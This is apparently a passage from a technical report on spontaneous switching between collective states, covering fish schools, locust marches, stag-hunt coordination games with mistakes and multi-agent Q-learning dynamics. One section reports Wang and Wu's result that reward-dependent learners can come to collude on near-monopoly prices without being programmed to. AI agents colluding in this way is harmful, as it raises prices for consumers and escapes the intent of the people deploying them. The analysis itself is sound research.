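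where N is the number of fish, P is the polarisation and the angle brackets denote averages over time. This is N times the variance of P. If 100 fish spend half their time with P near 1 and half with P near 0, χ is about 25. If P varies by only about 0.02 around a steady value, χ is about 0.04. Susceptibility peaked along the boundary between schooling and milling. Watching how much a school fluctuates can therefore show how easily an outside influence would move it, without anyone having to disturb it.

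### Two attractors, or one and a slow escape

Finding some groups of fish milling in a circle and others schooling in one direction under the same conditions does not prove that both states are attractors. *Noise-Induced Collective Memory in Schooling Fish* (Chan and Kanso, 2025) simulated 100 fish that avoid very close neighbours, align with those a little farther away and approach those beyond. When fish aligned with neighbours up to 2.8 body lengths away, all 300 runs ended in milling. At 3.4 body lengths they all ended in schooling, and at 3.1 about half ended in each.

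Chan and Kanso argue that their school has only one stable state at any alignment distance, and that milling and schooling exchange stability at about 3.1 body lengths. They describe the polarisation P by

dP = rP(1 − P) dt + σ dW.

Here r is the alignment distance minus 3.1, dt is a short time step, and σ dW is a random change of strength σ. A negative r pulls P towards 0 (milling), and a positive r pulls it towards 1 (schooling). Near r = 0 the pull is so weak that a run may end before the school has left the unstable state. Longer runs would narrow the range in which both outcomes appear, but the range would remain if both states were true attractors.

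A slow escape can also produce hysteresis. When the researchers gradually raised and then lowered the alignment distance at an intermediate noise level, the school's formation depended strongly on its past. At high noise, both milling and hysteresis disappeared.

The case for a single stable state is incomplete, because Chan and Kanso chose their equation to resemble the simulations instead of deriving it from the fish's rules. At their lowest noise level, a polarised school did not return to milling when they reduced the alignment distance, even though they waited 400 time units at each value. A second stable state could also explain this result.

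A single slow escape cannot explain why the shiners returned to milling many times, but the wall might have repeatedly broken up polarised schools and restarted the process. Chan and Kanso leave open which mechanism applies to real schools in tanks. They propose using experimental data to reconstruct the forces on the group's order parameters, much as Yates and colleagues did for locusts.

### Reversing the direction of rotation

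A milling group can also reverse its rotation. Clockwise and anticlockwise mills are mirror images, so neither has an advantage unless the animals or their surroundings favour one side. Tunstrøm and colleagues found both directions equally likely at every group size.

Giraldo-Barreto and Holubec (2026), in *Cohesion from Action-Dependent Perception in Decision-Based Active Matter*, measured how often such reversals occur in a simulation of 200 particles in open space. At each step, a particle can turn left, turn right or go straight on. The simulation scores each option by the particle's total alignment with up to seven of the nearest particles in the direction it would face. The particle takes the option with the highest score, and noise then adds a random turn. This rule helps to hold the group together without a separate rule of attraction, because an option scores higher if it brings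 more aligned neighbours into view.

The group reversed its rotation least often at intermediate noise. With random turns of up to about 14° either way, it reversed roughly once in 500 steps. At about 40° it reversed only once in 25,000 steps, and at about 83° once in 100. At low noise the group could also fly straight, and it could switch from one rotation to the other by passing through this state. At intermediate noise the straight-flying state disappeared and reversals became rare. At higher noise the two rotations slowed and merged into a disordered swarm, which made reversing easy again.

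The minimum reversal rate is uncertain, because at one reversal per 25,000 steps the standard set of 25 runs would contain only about 13 reversals. But the rate rises on either side of the minimum by much more than this uncertainty. Reducing the noise in a group can therefore make it switch more often, if less noise makes an intermediate state possible.

### Ruling out an outside cause

The ring and the tank did not change during the recordings, so a reversal that begins at a wall is still spontaneous under the definition used here, like the reversals behind a fixed disc in the Vicsek flock. But the switching time then depends on the container as well as the animals. Tunstrøm and colleagues recorded the school's distance from the wall throughout, which let them separate some of these effects. Switches between polarised swimming and milling occurred both near the wall and away from it, while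 switches from polarised swimming to swarming happened mostly near it. Boundaries may affect marching locusts less. In *The effect of changing topography on the coordinated marching of locust nymphs*, narrowing the path from 15 to 5 centimetres did not disrupt the march.

A vibration or a change of light could have startled the animals without the experimenters noticing. A strong disturbance of this kind was probably not the main cause of the locusts' switches, because it could turn 40 locusts as readily as 10, whereas the time between switches grew exponentially with group size. Escudero, Yates and colleagues (2010), in *Ergodic directional switching in mobile insect groups*, likewise attribute the noise to the limited number of locusts. A weak or local disturbance is harder to rule out, because it may affect a larger group less.

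The locusts spent more time marching in one direction than the other. Yates and colleagues attributed this to recordings that were too short, but a steady bias, such as from a slight slope or uneven lighting, would have produced the same imbalance.

Hunger and fatigue arise inside the animals, but they can change the rule an animal follows, so a switch that looks spontaneous may be a response to a changed parameter. Discarding the first two hours of locust data reduced this problem but did not remove it.

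Unnoticed disturbances are most likely to matter when a group already switches on its own, because Calovi and colleagues found that their simulated school was most responsive under those conditions. Filming two separate groups side by side would help detect disturbances that reach both, since these should make the groups switch at the same moment more often than they would by chance.

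## Coordination games with occasional mistakes

Locusts gain nothing by marching clockwise rather than anticlockwise, but some conventions benefit their followers more than others. Economists have asked whether a group whose members occasionally make mistakes will end up at the better convention. Because economists specify the payoffs and the mistakes in their models, they can calculate how often the group switches conventions instead of inferring it from recordings.

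Game theorists call a set of choices a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing their choice while the others keep theirs. The equilibrium is strict if any such change would leave the player worse off. A coordination game has several strict equilibria, and each is a possible convention. If players always choose the best reply to what the others are doing, a group that reaches a convention never leaves it.

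Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 1990 that players make mistakes. Play then never settles permanently and tends to move from one equilibrium to another, as Wicks and Greenwald recount in *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions with Applications to Multiagent Learning* (2012). Kandori, Mailath and Rob, in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993), and Young, in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), worked out which equilibria such a group plays most of the time.

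### Ten players hunting stag or hare

Suppose ten players each choose between hunting stag and hunting hare. Catching a stag takes cooperation, so stag pays 20 times the share of the group that hunts it. Hare always pays 13. Stag therefore pays more when over 65% of the group hunts it, which means at least seven players. In every round, each player chooses the option that pays more at the last round's shares, but has an independent 5% chance of choosing the other by mistake.

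Both conventions are strict Nash equilibria. A player who switches to hare while the others hunt stag earns 13 instead of 20, and one who switches to stag while the others hunt hare earns 2 instead of 13. Stag is payoff-dominant, meaning that everyone earns more when all hunt stag than when all hunt hare. Hare is risk-dominant, which in a game like this means it is the better choice for a player who expects half the group to choose each option. That player would earn 10 from stag and 13 from hare.

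If three of ten stag hunters hunt hare by mistake in the same round, seven still hunt stag, and the other three return to it. If four make the mistake, only six hunt stag, so hunting hare becomes the better choice and the whole group switches. The four mistakes have to coincide, because players correct an isolated mistake in the next round. At least four players make a mistake together about once in 1,000 rounds. Once the group hunts hare, it returns to stag only if at least seven players make a mistake together, which happens about once in 12 million rounds. Over a long run, the group therefore hunts stag in only about one round in 12,500, although everyone would be better off hunting stag.

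Committed players can change this result. If three of the ten always hunt stag, the other seven must make four mistakes for the group to leave either convention, and the group spends half its time at each. With a fourth committed stag hunter, it spends about 96% of its time at stag.

### Resistance and the long-run state

The resistance of a move from one convention to another is the smallest number of mistakes that can cause it. In the example, the resistance is 4 from stag to hare and 7 from hare to stag. If each player errs with a small probability ε, the probability per round of leaving stag is about 210ε⁴, and that of leaving hare is about 120ε⁷. There are 210 ways to pick the four players who err in the first case and 120 ways to pick the seven in the second.

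The ratio of time at stag to time at hare is about 0.57ε³, which shrinks to zero as the error rate ε does. A state is stochastically stable if its share of the time stays above zero in this limit, so only hare is stochastically stable here. But each convention also lasts longer when mistakes are rarer. At an error rate of 1%, the group leaves stag about once in 500,000 rounds and hare about once in 860 billion.

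Kandori and colleagues showed that the risk-dominant equilibrium is selected in any symmetric game with two options and two strict symmetric equilibria. The risk-dominant option is the better reply even when slightly less than half the group chooses it, so its basin of attraction is larger and leaving it takes more mistakes than leaving the other.

With three or more conventions, comparing exits one by one is not enough, but Young proved a general theorem that covers this case. For each convention, we draw arrows between the conventions so that every other one leads to it, directly or through others, and we add up their resistances. The conventions with the smallest possible total are stochastically stable.

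Suppose it takes 5 mistakes to move from convention A to either B or C, 8 to move from B or C to A, 1 from B to C and 2 from C to B. For each convention, the smallest total number of mistakes in a set of moves that leads there from both of the others is 9 for A, 7 for B and 6 for C. The group therefore spends most of its time at C, even though leaving C takes only two mistakes and leaving A takes five. It often moves from C to B, but it soon returns, and it very rarely moves from either of them to A.

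Numerical calculations of the long-run state can give wrong answers because the probabilities involved are tiny. In a five-state example by Wicks and Greenwald, standard software calculated that the system spends half its time in each of two states, but the exact answer divides the time among four. Their algorithm avoids this error by merging states step by step and calculating the limit exactly.

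### The waiting time and ways to shorten it

The main objection to using stochastic stability as a prediction is that a large group may not reach its long-run state in any realistic time. With 50 players, the same payoffs and 5% errors, leaving stag takes 18 simultaneous mistakes, which happens about once in 70 billion rounds. Leaving hare takes 33, which happens about once in 2 × 10^30 rounds. If such a group starts at stag, it will still be hunting stag after any realistic period of observation, so its starting point predicts its behaviour better than its stochastically stable state does.

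Large groups also closely follow mean-field equations for a long time. *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games* (Benaïm and Weibull, 2003) shows how the random process relates to these equations and gives probabilistic bounds on how long the process takes to leave the neighbourhood of an attractor.

These waiting times assume that every player responds to the whole group. In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993), Glenn Ellison showed that the wait can be short if players respond only to a few neighbours. If the 50 players stand in a ring and respond only to the two players next to them, a stag hunter with one stag-hunting and one hare-hunting neighbour expects 10 from stag and 13 from hare, and so switches to hare. When two adjacent players err in the same round, hare spreads from them by one player in each direction every round and takes over the ring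 in about 24 rounds. Some adjacent pair errs about once in eight rounds, so the wait falls from 70 billion rounds to a few dozen. The first pair appears sooner in a longer ring, just as the first droplet appears sooner in a larger flock.

Local interaction does not make it easier to switch back from hare to stag. A row of stag hunters among hare hunters shrinks from both ends, because the player at each end has a hare-hunting neighbour. Only clusters of hare hunters grow on the ring, so the players leave stag once and then practically never return. The two-direction flocks, by contrast, kept reversing because droplets of either direction could grow. When two conventions are equally good, such as two arbitrary names for an object, neither has the advantage that hare has here.

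In *The spread of innovations in social networks* (2010), Andrea Montanari and Amin Saberi found that a new convention spreads much more slowly through well-connected networks with many long-range links than through networks in which people are mostly linked to others nearby. Long-range links speed up an epidemic because one infected contact can be enough to infect a person. But a person usually adopts a new convention only after several contacts have, and long-range links scatter the early adopters among people who mostly know followers of the old one.

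Noise can also speed up the switch to a new convention. Gabriel Kreindler and Peyton Young showed in *Rapid innovation diffusion in social networks* (2014) that a new convention spreads quickly through a network of any size or shape if its payoff advantage is large enough and people's responses are noisy enough.

Log-linear learning, also called the logit rule, shows why. Under this rule a player is more likely to make a mistake that costs less. If a share x of the group hunts stag, the odds of choosing stag over hare are

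exp((20x − 13)/T),

where the temperature T sets the amount of noise. With two options this is the majority-copying rule with a bias. For the stag-hare payoffs, the majority force β is 5/T and the bias h is 0.3 towards hare.

When the temperature T is about 2.4, a member of a unanimous group of stag hunters errs 5% of the time. If everyone in a large group chooses at once, the share of stag hunters falls from 100% to 95%, then to 93% and 91%, because each mistake lowers the payoff from stag and makes further mistakes more likely. After about 20 rounds the share falls to 65%, and the group switches to hare. The group has no barrier to cross, because stag is not an attractor at this temperature. If the error rate were fixed at 5%, even a group of 50 players would stay at stag for about 70 billion rounds.

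If the temperature T is low enough that a player errs only 1% of the time when everyone hunts stag, stag is an attractor again and a large group has to wait to leave it. *Path to Stochastic Stability* (Jaleel and Shamma, 2018) shows that, for log-linear learners who revise one at a time, this wait is of the order of exp(H/T) at low temperature, where H is the total payoff that players give up along the easiest way out. The first of the ten players to leave stag gives up 7, and the next three give up 5, 3 and 1, so H is 16. Leaving hare takes six players, who give up 11, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, so H is 36. Hare is therefore still harder to leave when resistance is measured by lost payoff instead of the number of mistakes.

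Jaleel and Shamma also cite a result that the group will very probably visit every state inside the attractor before leaving it. The group's behaviour before it leaves can therefore be studied separately from its long-run state. Jaleel and Shamma argue that this matters most for engineered systems, which have a limited lifetime.

### Which mistakes players make

A fixed error rate and log-linear learning produce mistakes in different ways, which accounts for the gap between 70 billion rounds and 20. The choice between them can also change which convention the group favours. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, objected that earlier models assumed the same mistake rate in every state without justifying it. If mistakes are experiments, players who already earn the highest payoff in the game have little reason to experiment.

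In their example, everyone earns 8 at one convention and 6 at the other. In a large group, about 40% must make mistakes to leave the convention that pays 8, and about 60% to leave the risk-dominant one that pays 6. With equal mistake rates, the group therefore ends up earning 6. Bergin and Lipman then kept the mistake rate at ε around the worse-paying convention but lowered it to ε^a around the better-paying one. Once a exceeds about 1.5, simultaneous mistakes by 40% of the group at the better-paying convention become less likely than simultaneous mistakes by 60% at the other, and the group ends up earning 8.

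Their general theorem covers any finite population and almost any way mistakes could affect play. Any long-run outcome that is possible without mistakes, including any strict equilibrium of the usual models, remains possible with rare mistakes if mistake rates vary between states in a suitable way. So rare mistakes select a particular convention only because of what the modeller assumes about mistake rates.

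This objection has an important limit. If the mistake rates in different states stay in fixed proportion as they shrink, the stochastically stable states do not change. But a real group makes mistakes at some particular rate, and it can spend nearly all its time at a convention that is not stochastically stable. In the stag-hare game, suppose players err 5% of the time at hare and 0.2% at stag. The group then leaves stag only about once in 300 million rounds and spends about 96% of its time there. If both rates shrink in the same proportion, hare becomes the usual convention again once the error rate at hare falls below about 1.6%.

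Mistakes could plausibly be rarer at either convention. They should be rarer at stag if satisfied players experiment less, but rarer at hare if players avoid mistakes with larger losses, because a lone mistake lowers a player's payoff by 11 at hare and by 7 at stag. Bergin and Lipman conclude that the theory needs a model of why mistakes happen, without choosing between such arguments. Artificial learners make mistakes by exploring, so the programmer's settings provide part of that model.

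Risk dominance also matters only if players make mistakes independently. If a shared cause made all ten players make mistakes together, and did so equally often under either convention, the group would spend half its time at each.

### How the learning rule changes the outcome

In Young's adaptive play model, players are drawn from a large population and respond to a random sample of past choices. Wicks and Greenwald computed a two-player version, in which each player has a record of the other's last m choices, samples s of them and usually chooses the best reply to that sample. If the record contains two choices of each kind and the player samples two, the chance that both are a given option is one in six. Sampling can therefore help a group leave a mixed state, but it cannot disturb an established convention by itself, because every sample from a uniform record is the same.

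Very short memories can prevent coordination. Wicks and Greenwald considered two players who each earn 5 if both use a Dvorak keyboard, 4 if both use QWERTY and nothing if they differ. With m = s = 1, each player chooses the keyboard the other used last. If they start on different keyboards, they swap in every round until one of them makes a mistake. As the mistake rate approaches zero, the share of time they spend on different keyboards approaches half, and the share on each convention approaches a quarter, even though they would both earn more with Dvorak. In another coordination game, with m and s up to 4, the risk-dominant convention was the only stochastically stable state whenever players sampled at least two choices.

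Two learning rules can also produce the same long-run behaviour but different rates of switching between states. Jaleel and Shamma compared log-linear learning with Metropolis learning, in which a player tries one random option and compares its payoff only with that of the current choice. In the class of games they study, the long-run share of time spent in each state is the same under both rules. But when there are three or more options, Metropolis learning can make it easier to leave an attractor than log-linear learning does.

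Suppose a player has three options with payoffs of 10, 4 and 3, and is currently using the one with a payoff of 4. Metropolis learning counts a switch to the worst option as a loss of 1, while log-linear learning counts it as a loss of 7 because it compares every option with the best one. A Metropolis learner that has left its best option can therefore switch between poor options more easily, which may make another attractor easier to reach.

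Jaleel and Shamma also simulated 15 sensors that switched on or off to cover an area. Over 20 short runs, the sensors first reached an equilibrium after an average of 43 steps with log-linear learning and 64 with Metropolis learning. In longer runs at higher noise, sensors using Metropolis learning left the best arrangement for long periods, while those using log-linear learning returned to it at once. But each sensor had only two settings, and in that case the formulas for the two rules make any given switch at most twice as likely under one rule as under the other. Much of the difference in the longer runs may therefore be chance.

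Other rules lead to a different convention. Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested two rules on a stag hunt with two players and two stages. The players earned 3.75 each only if both chose stag in both stages, and 1 each if they hunted hare together. Over 100 runs of 10,000 updates, players using log-linear learning came to favour hare, while those using a rule designed by Jason Marden and colleagues came to favour stag.

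Under Marden's rule, each player is content or discontent. A content player repeats its last choice except for rare experiments, and stays content as long as nobody changes their choice. A discontent player chooses at random. After a change, each player becomes content with probability ε^(1−r), where r is its current reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and otherwise becomes discontent. One experiment can therefore unsettle a convention, whether good or bad, and the players then search at random until they are all content.

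The rule favours stag because players are more likely to become content when their rewards are high. In the ten-player game, suppose unanimous stag gives each player a reward of 1, hare gives 0.65, and ε = 0.05. If all ten try stag together, they all become content. If they all try hare, each has about a 35% chance of becoming content, so all ten do so together only about once in 36,000 tries.

But under the rule, a content player in a group of n players must experiment with probability at most εⁿ. With ten players and ε = 0.05, someone in a content group experiments only about once in a trillion rounds. A group that has settled on hare would take far longer to leave it than under the original rule, where seven players have to err together. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees cover only the long run and that the speed of convergence remains an open question.

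## Populations of Q-learners

The stag hunters in the previous section know the reward for each choice, and the modeller sets how often they make mistakes. A Q-learner starts without knowing the rewards. It keeps an estimate of the reward that each action leads to, called the action's Q-value, and improves that estimate only by trying the action. A group's behaviour does not reveal its Q-values, which can change for a long time while every agent keeps doing the same thing. The behaviour can then change without any unusual run of mistakes.

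### Learning values and choosing actions

Suppose a learner faces the same game in every round. After taking action a and receiving reward r, it replaces its Q-value for that action, Q(a), with

Q(a) + α [r + γ max Q − Q(a)].

Here α is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor and max Q is the learner's highest current Q-value, which stands for the rewards it expects later. The bracket is the gap between the new evidence and the old estimate, and the learner closes a fraction α of it. The Q-values of the other actions stay the same. If the learner's best action always gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.8, the Q-value of that action approaches 5, because 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.

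Under Boltzmann exploration, also called softmax, the learner picks action a with probability

exp(Q(a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(b)/T),

where the sum runs over all actions b and T is the temperature. If two Q-values differ by 1, the learner picks the better action 73% of the time at T = 1 and 99% of the time at T = 0.2. This is the logit rule again, with learned estimates in place of known payoffs.

The learning rate, α, determines how quickly past rewards lose their influence on a Q-learner. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021) shows that without discounting of future rewards, a regularly updated Q-value is an average of past rewards whose weights shrink exponentially with age. At α = 0.01, a reward from 100 updates ago has 37% of the weight of the latest one. At α = 0.1, the weight falls to 35% after only 10 updates.

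A single Q-learner is guaranteed to find the best actions under certain conditions, including that its environment does not change. When several Q-learners interact, each one changes the others' environment as it learns. If nine hunters start to explore more, the tenth gets less reward from hunting stag than before. When the tenth adapts by hunting hare more often, the other nine also get less reward from hunting stag.

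### Noise that nobody adds

Q-learners choose actions randomly through softmax, and their value estimates are also noisy because they learn from individual rewards. Suppose each hunter meets one random partner per round. Hunting stag gives a reward of 20 if the partner also hunts stag and nothing otherwise, while hunting hare always gives 13. If 80% of the group hunts stag, the average reward for hunting stag is 16, but any single reward is either 20 or 0, with a standard deviation of 8.

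The fading average smooths these rewards. For a learner that keeps hunting stag and has γ = 0, the standard deviation of the Q-value is 8√(α/(2 − α)), which is about 0.6 at α = 0.01 and 1.8 at α = 0.1. Chance alone puts the Q-value of stag below 13 about 5% of the time at α = 0.1, but practically never at α = 0.01. An estimate that is too low can also persist, because a learner that undervalues stag hunts it less often and so has fewer chances to correct the estimate.

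Learners can reduce this noise by collecting more experience before each update. *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning* (Galla, 2009) studies two players who hold their strategies fixed for a batch of N rounds and then update on the average result. Unlike Q-learners, they also learn the payoffs they would have received from the actions they did not take. The error in each update shrinks as 1/√N, so a batch of 100 rounds has a tenth of the error of a single round.

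One of Galla's games is the prisoner's dilemma, in which the players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. With infinitely large batches and some forgetting, the players settle at fixed probabilities of defecting. With finite batches, the probabilities keep fluctuating around those values, and the width of the fluctuations again shrinks as 1/√N.

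Sampling noise can also sustain a cycle that would otherwise die out. Without noise, Galla's rock-paper-scissors players spiral in towards choosing each option a third of the time, if they forget fast enough. At one of the settings he simulated, his formulas imply that one turn of the spiral takes about 108 updates and shrinks a disturbance by about 60%. New sampling errors restart the spiral before it dies away, so the players keep cycling irregularly. *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics* (2011) finds similar cycles with a learning rule that converges when the players know each other's strategies.

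Batch size can affect switching in the same way as group size. Adding agents reduces the noise in the majority-copying model, and larger batches reduce it in Galla's model, which always has two players. If two such learners had two conventions to choose from, the switching time should therefore grow exponentially with the batch size, though Galla did not test this. He reports that where the dynamics neither pull the players back to a state nor push them away from it, the time they take to leave its neighbourhood grows only in proportion to the batch size.

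### Cooperation that lasts two million rounds

In *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) ran two ordinary Q-learners on the same prisoner's dilemma. The learners updated after every round and did not condition their choices on earlier moves. They had a learning rate of 0.01, a temperature of 1 and, in the main runs, a discount factor of 0.8.

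In one run, the two learners began with cooperation probabilities of 90% and 70%. They soon cooperated almost always and seemed to have settled, but cooperation collapsed after about two million rounds. One learner then defected almost all the time while the other still cooperated fairly often. Eventually both began to oscillate and never stopped. A pair that started at 50% and 48% went straight to the unequal phase and began to oscillate after about 70,000 rounds.

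Earlier equations for Q-learning predicted instead that both learners would reach a cooperation probability of about 23% within a few hundred rounds and stay there. Goll and colleagues traced the error to an assumption, made by Karl Tuyls and others in 2003, that learners update all their Q-values in every round. Under that assumption the discount factor has no effect, because the term γ max Q raises the Q-values of both actions equally and softmax depends only on their difference. The equations also don't track how high the Q-values are.

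Other researchers noticed the mismatch but changed the algorithm to fit the equations. One variant takes larger steps for rarely chosen actions. Another collects a batch of experience and then updates every action in it, and the old equations describe it well for batches of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 rounds. Goll and colleagues corrected the equations instead. If a learner chooses action a with probability π(a), its Q-value moves on average to

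Q(a) + α π(a) [average reward of a + γ max Q − Q(a)].

With the added factor π(a), the Q-value of an action the learner rarely takes also rarely changes. The model then has four variables, two Q-values for each learner, whereas the old equations had only the two cooperation probabilities.

Two Q-learners can cooperate for a long time because they rarely try defection, so their estimates of its value rise slowly. While both cooperate, each earns 3 per round, and the Q-value of cooperation approaches 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. A lone defection earns 5, so the Q-value of defection should be 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17, and a learner with these Q-values would mostly defect. But if a learner's Q-value for defection is still 3, it defects only about once in 160,000 rounds, and each defection raises that Q-value by just 0.14. Defection becomes more frequent as the gap between the two Q-values closes, so the final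 collapse is fast compared with the period of cooperation before it.

The unequal phase has a similar cause. When the second learner almost always defects, the first learner's Q-values settle near 4 for cooperation and 5 for defection, and it cooperates 27% of the time. The second learner's Q-values should then be about 9.1 for cooperation and 10.4 for defection, which would make it cooperate fairly often. It keeps defecting because it tries cooperation so rarely that its Q-value for cooperation stays too low.

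When the second learner finally cooperates more, the first earns more from both actions. But the first defects more often, so it updates its Q-value for defection faster and almost stops cooperating. The second learner then earns less, so its Q-value for defection falls quickly and it cooperates even more. The learners have now swapped roles, and the process repeats with a shorter period.

At a temperature of 1, this oscillation appears once the discount factor exceeds about 0.75. The equilibrium at 23% cooperation still exists above that value, but learners no longer approach it if their starting probabilities differ even slightly. Two learners with identical starting probabilities do approach it in the noise-free model, although a pair that starts at 90% each needs at least 40 million rounds. In the actual algorithm, random draws would soon make the two learners' probabilities differ.

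Goll and colleagues call the long phases metastable, but this report uses that word for attractors that a group leaves by chance. Their equations are deterministic and still reproduce both the collapse of cooperation and the end of the unequal phase, so these apparent switches are slow drift. The later role swaps are cycling. Chance affects when a particular pair changes its behaviour, but the pair would change even without it.

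The timing of departures also helps distinguish drift from chance. A group in a true metastable state has the same chance of leaving in every round, whereas a drifting pair becomes more likely to leave as its neglected Q-values catch up. If the cause is drift, repeated runs from the same start should therefore last for roughly similar times, and someone who can read the Q-values can predict the change.

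Starting values also matter. Goll and colleagues found no long phases when all Q-values started around 25, the most that any action could be worth. Whichever action a learner tries then turns out worse than estimated, so the learner tries the other one, and neither estimate gets far out of date. Exploring at a fixed minimum rate should help for the same reason. These remedies do not solve the underlying problem, which is that each learner's environment keeps changing.

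The experiment has only two learners, and they have no second convention to move to because the prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium. But learners are slow to update their estimates of neglected actions whatever the size of the group or the number of equilibria. In a large group that has followed one convention for a long time, each learner's estimate of the alternative may be badly out of date. If these estimates are too low, they can keep the group in a behaviour that its members would leave if they knew the current payoffs.

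### Raising exploration and lowering it again

Programmers often vary the temperature during training, so that learners first explore widely and later use what they have learned. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) shows that such a schedule can move learners permanently from one equilibrium to another. It uses catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how a small change in a parameter can make a stable state disappear.

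In their stag hunt, two players earn 3 each if both hunt stag and 1.5 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter earns 2 and the stag hunter nothing. Suppose both players hunt stag with probability x. Stag then pays 2.5x − 1.5 more than hare, so at equilibrium under softmax

ln(x/(1 − x)) = (2.5x − 1.5)/T.

This is the majority-copying model with a majority force of 0.625/T and a bias of 0.2 towards hare. Raising the temperature weakens the majority force while the bias stays the same. Solving the equation gives the path of two players who start at stag, as T slowly rises to 0.6 and then falls again:

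| Temperature T | Stag hunting as T rises | Stag hunting as T falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99% | 0.06% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 0.7% |
| 0.35 | 88% | 1.5% |
| 0.4 | 3% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 12% | 12% |

The stag equilibrium disappears at a temperature of about 0.36, when the players still hunt stag 82% of the time. They then move to the only remaining equilibrium, where they mostly hunt hare. When exploration decreases again, the stag equilibrium reappears, but the players are outside its basin of attraction. This is a tipping point with hysteresis, and the players end up earning half as much as before.

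Leonardos and Piliouras prove that, whatever the players' exploration rates, this game has no equilibrium between 50% and 60% stag hunting, so no continuous path of equilibria leads back to stag. One player can cause the fall from stag by exploring enough. In another game, where the better convention is also the risk-dominant one, the same exploration schedule moves the players to it. With suitable payoffs, exploring can produce an arbitrarily large gain or loss.

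The outcome is less predictable when the players prefer different conventions. In the battle of the sexes game, two players want to coordinate, but one earns more at the first convention and the other at the second. A continuous path of equilibria connects the two conventions, and the move caused by exploration may not last. When the first player's exploration schedule was kept the same, different schedules for the second player led to different conventions.

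These calculations rely on the simplified equations that Goll and colleagues criticise, in which learners update every Q-value at once. Ordinary Q-learners have the same equilibria, so the temperature at which the stag equilibrium disappears does not change. But they may take much longer to leave stag, or may oscillate afterwards. Sampling noise can instead make a pair leave stag early, because the barrier is already low just before the equilibrium disappears.

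A switch caused by an exploration schedule can be pushed, even though the schedule is part of the learning program. If the program raises the temperature at round 10,000 whatever the learners have done, the increase does not depend on the group, just as it would not if an engineer raised it by hand. A schedule also affects every learner at once, so adding learners does not protect the group as it does against independent noise.

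The answer changes if learners explore more when their own rewards fall. The rule linking exploration to rewards stays fixed, so only the group's state sets the temperature, and a switch that begins this way is spontaneous.

### Exploring less when rewards are high

Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, analyse a rule of this second kind. Their learners are not Q-learners. Each player holds a belief about how the others choose in every situation and plays a softmax response to it, taking future rewards into account. Learning proceeds in long epochs:

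1. The players keep their strategies fixed and collect observations of the others' actions, which may be noisy.
2. Each player decides at random whether to test its belief against these observations.
3. A player whose belief fails the test draws a new one at random. A player whose belief passes usually keeps it, but draws a new one anyway with probability ξ^f(V).
4. Players with new beliefs compute new responses.

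Here ξ is a small number, V is the total discounted reward the player expects, and f is an increasing function the designer chooses for that player. The higher the reward a player expects, the less often it explores. As exploration and testing errors become rare, the stochastically stable states are approximate equilibria in which the lowest f(V) among the players is as high as possible.

Suppose two players have f(V) = V and earn 5 and 3 at one equilibrium and 4 each at another. With ξ = 0.1, the player earning 3 explores about once in 1,000 tests, while each player at the equal equilibrium explores about once in 10,000. One player's exploration is enough to upset an equilibrium, because its new behaviour can make everyone else's beliefs fail their tests. The group therefore leaves the unequal equilibrium about five times as often as the equal one, and the worst-off player largely determines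 how long an equilibrium lasts.

Different exploration rules can reverse this result. If f halves the value for the first player only, the relevant numbers become 2.5 and 3 at the unequal equilibrium and 2 and 4 at the equal one. The smaller number is now higher at the unequal equilibrium (2.5 rather than 2), so the group favours that equilibrium, which pays the first player 5. Making one player explore more readily steers the group towards equilibria that pay that player more.

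Unlike a fixed mistake rate, the rule favours stag over hare in the ten-player game, because everyone earns more at stag. The size of each basin hardly matters, since a single exploration can start the population moving away from either convention.

Wang and Wu apply the theorem to firms that repeatedly decide how much to produce. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their total output. If each chooses its most profitable output given the other's, both produce 4 units and earn 16. If both produce 3, they earn 18, but either could earn 20 once by producing 4. Firms that remember recent output can deter this by both producing 4 units for two rounds after one of them cheats. That costs the cheating firm 2 per round, which outweighs its gain of 2 if it values profit in the next round at more than about 62% of profit in the present one.

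Competition in every round remains an equilibrium, but firms earn less there, explore more and leave it sooner. Wang and Wu prove that if firms are patient, have long enough memory, observe accurately enough and use suitable learning settings, each firm earns more in every stochastically stable state than the lowest profit any firm earns under competition. For identical firms, profits can come close to those of a monopoly. The firms come to collude although nobody programmed them to maximise joint profit. Longer memory never lowers the minimum value that the rule selects.

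The theorem identifies the equilibrium that lasts longest, but does not estimate how long the group takes to reach it. In the two-player example, the group leaves the unequal equilibrium 5 times as often as the equal one when ξ is 0.1, and 50 times as often when ξ is 0.01. At the lower value, however, it leaves the unequal equilibrium only about once in a million tests. The learners also need a model of the game and coordinated epochs, and the number of remembered histories grows quickly with memory length. Wang and Wu cite simulations in which Q-learners also sustain collusion, but their theorem does not directly explain those results.

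### Learners that differ

Differences in exploration matter less when learners compete. Leonardos and colleagues studied networks of players whose payoffs, suitably weighted, always sum to zero. If every player explores at some positive rate, the learning equations have only one equilibrium, however much the rates differ. Players approach it exponentially fast from any start in which they give every action some chance, so the group has no second attractor to switch to. If some players do not explore at all, the group can cycle.

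Differences in agents' beliefs can decide which convention a group adopts, even if they later disappear. *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Multi-Population Learning in Network Games* (Hu, Soh and Piliouras, 2023) models large populations whose members play against members of neighbouring populations. The agents use smooth fictitious play, in which each agent estimates how often the others choose each action and makes a softmax response to that estimate. All agents then see the same average behaviour and add it to their past observations.

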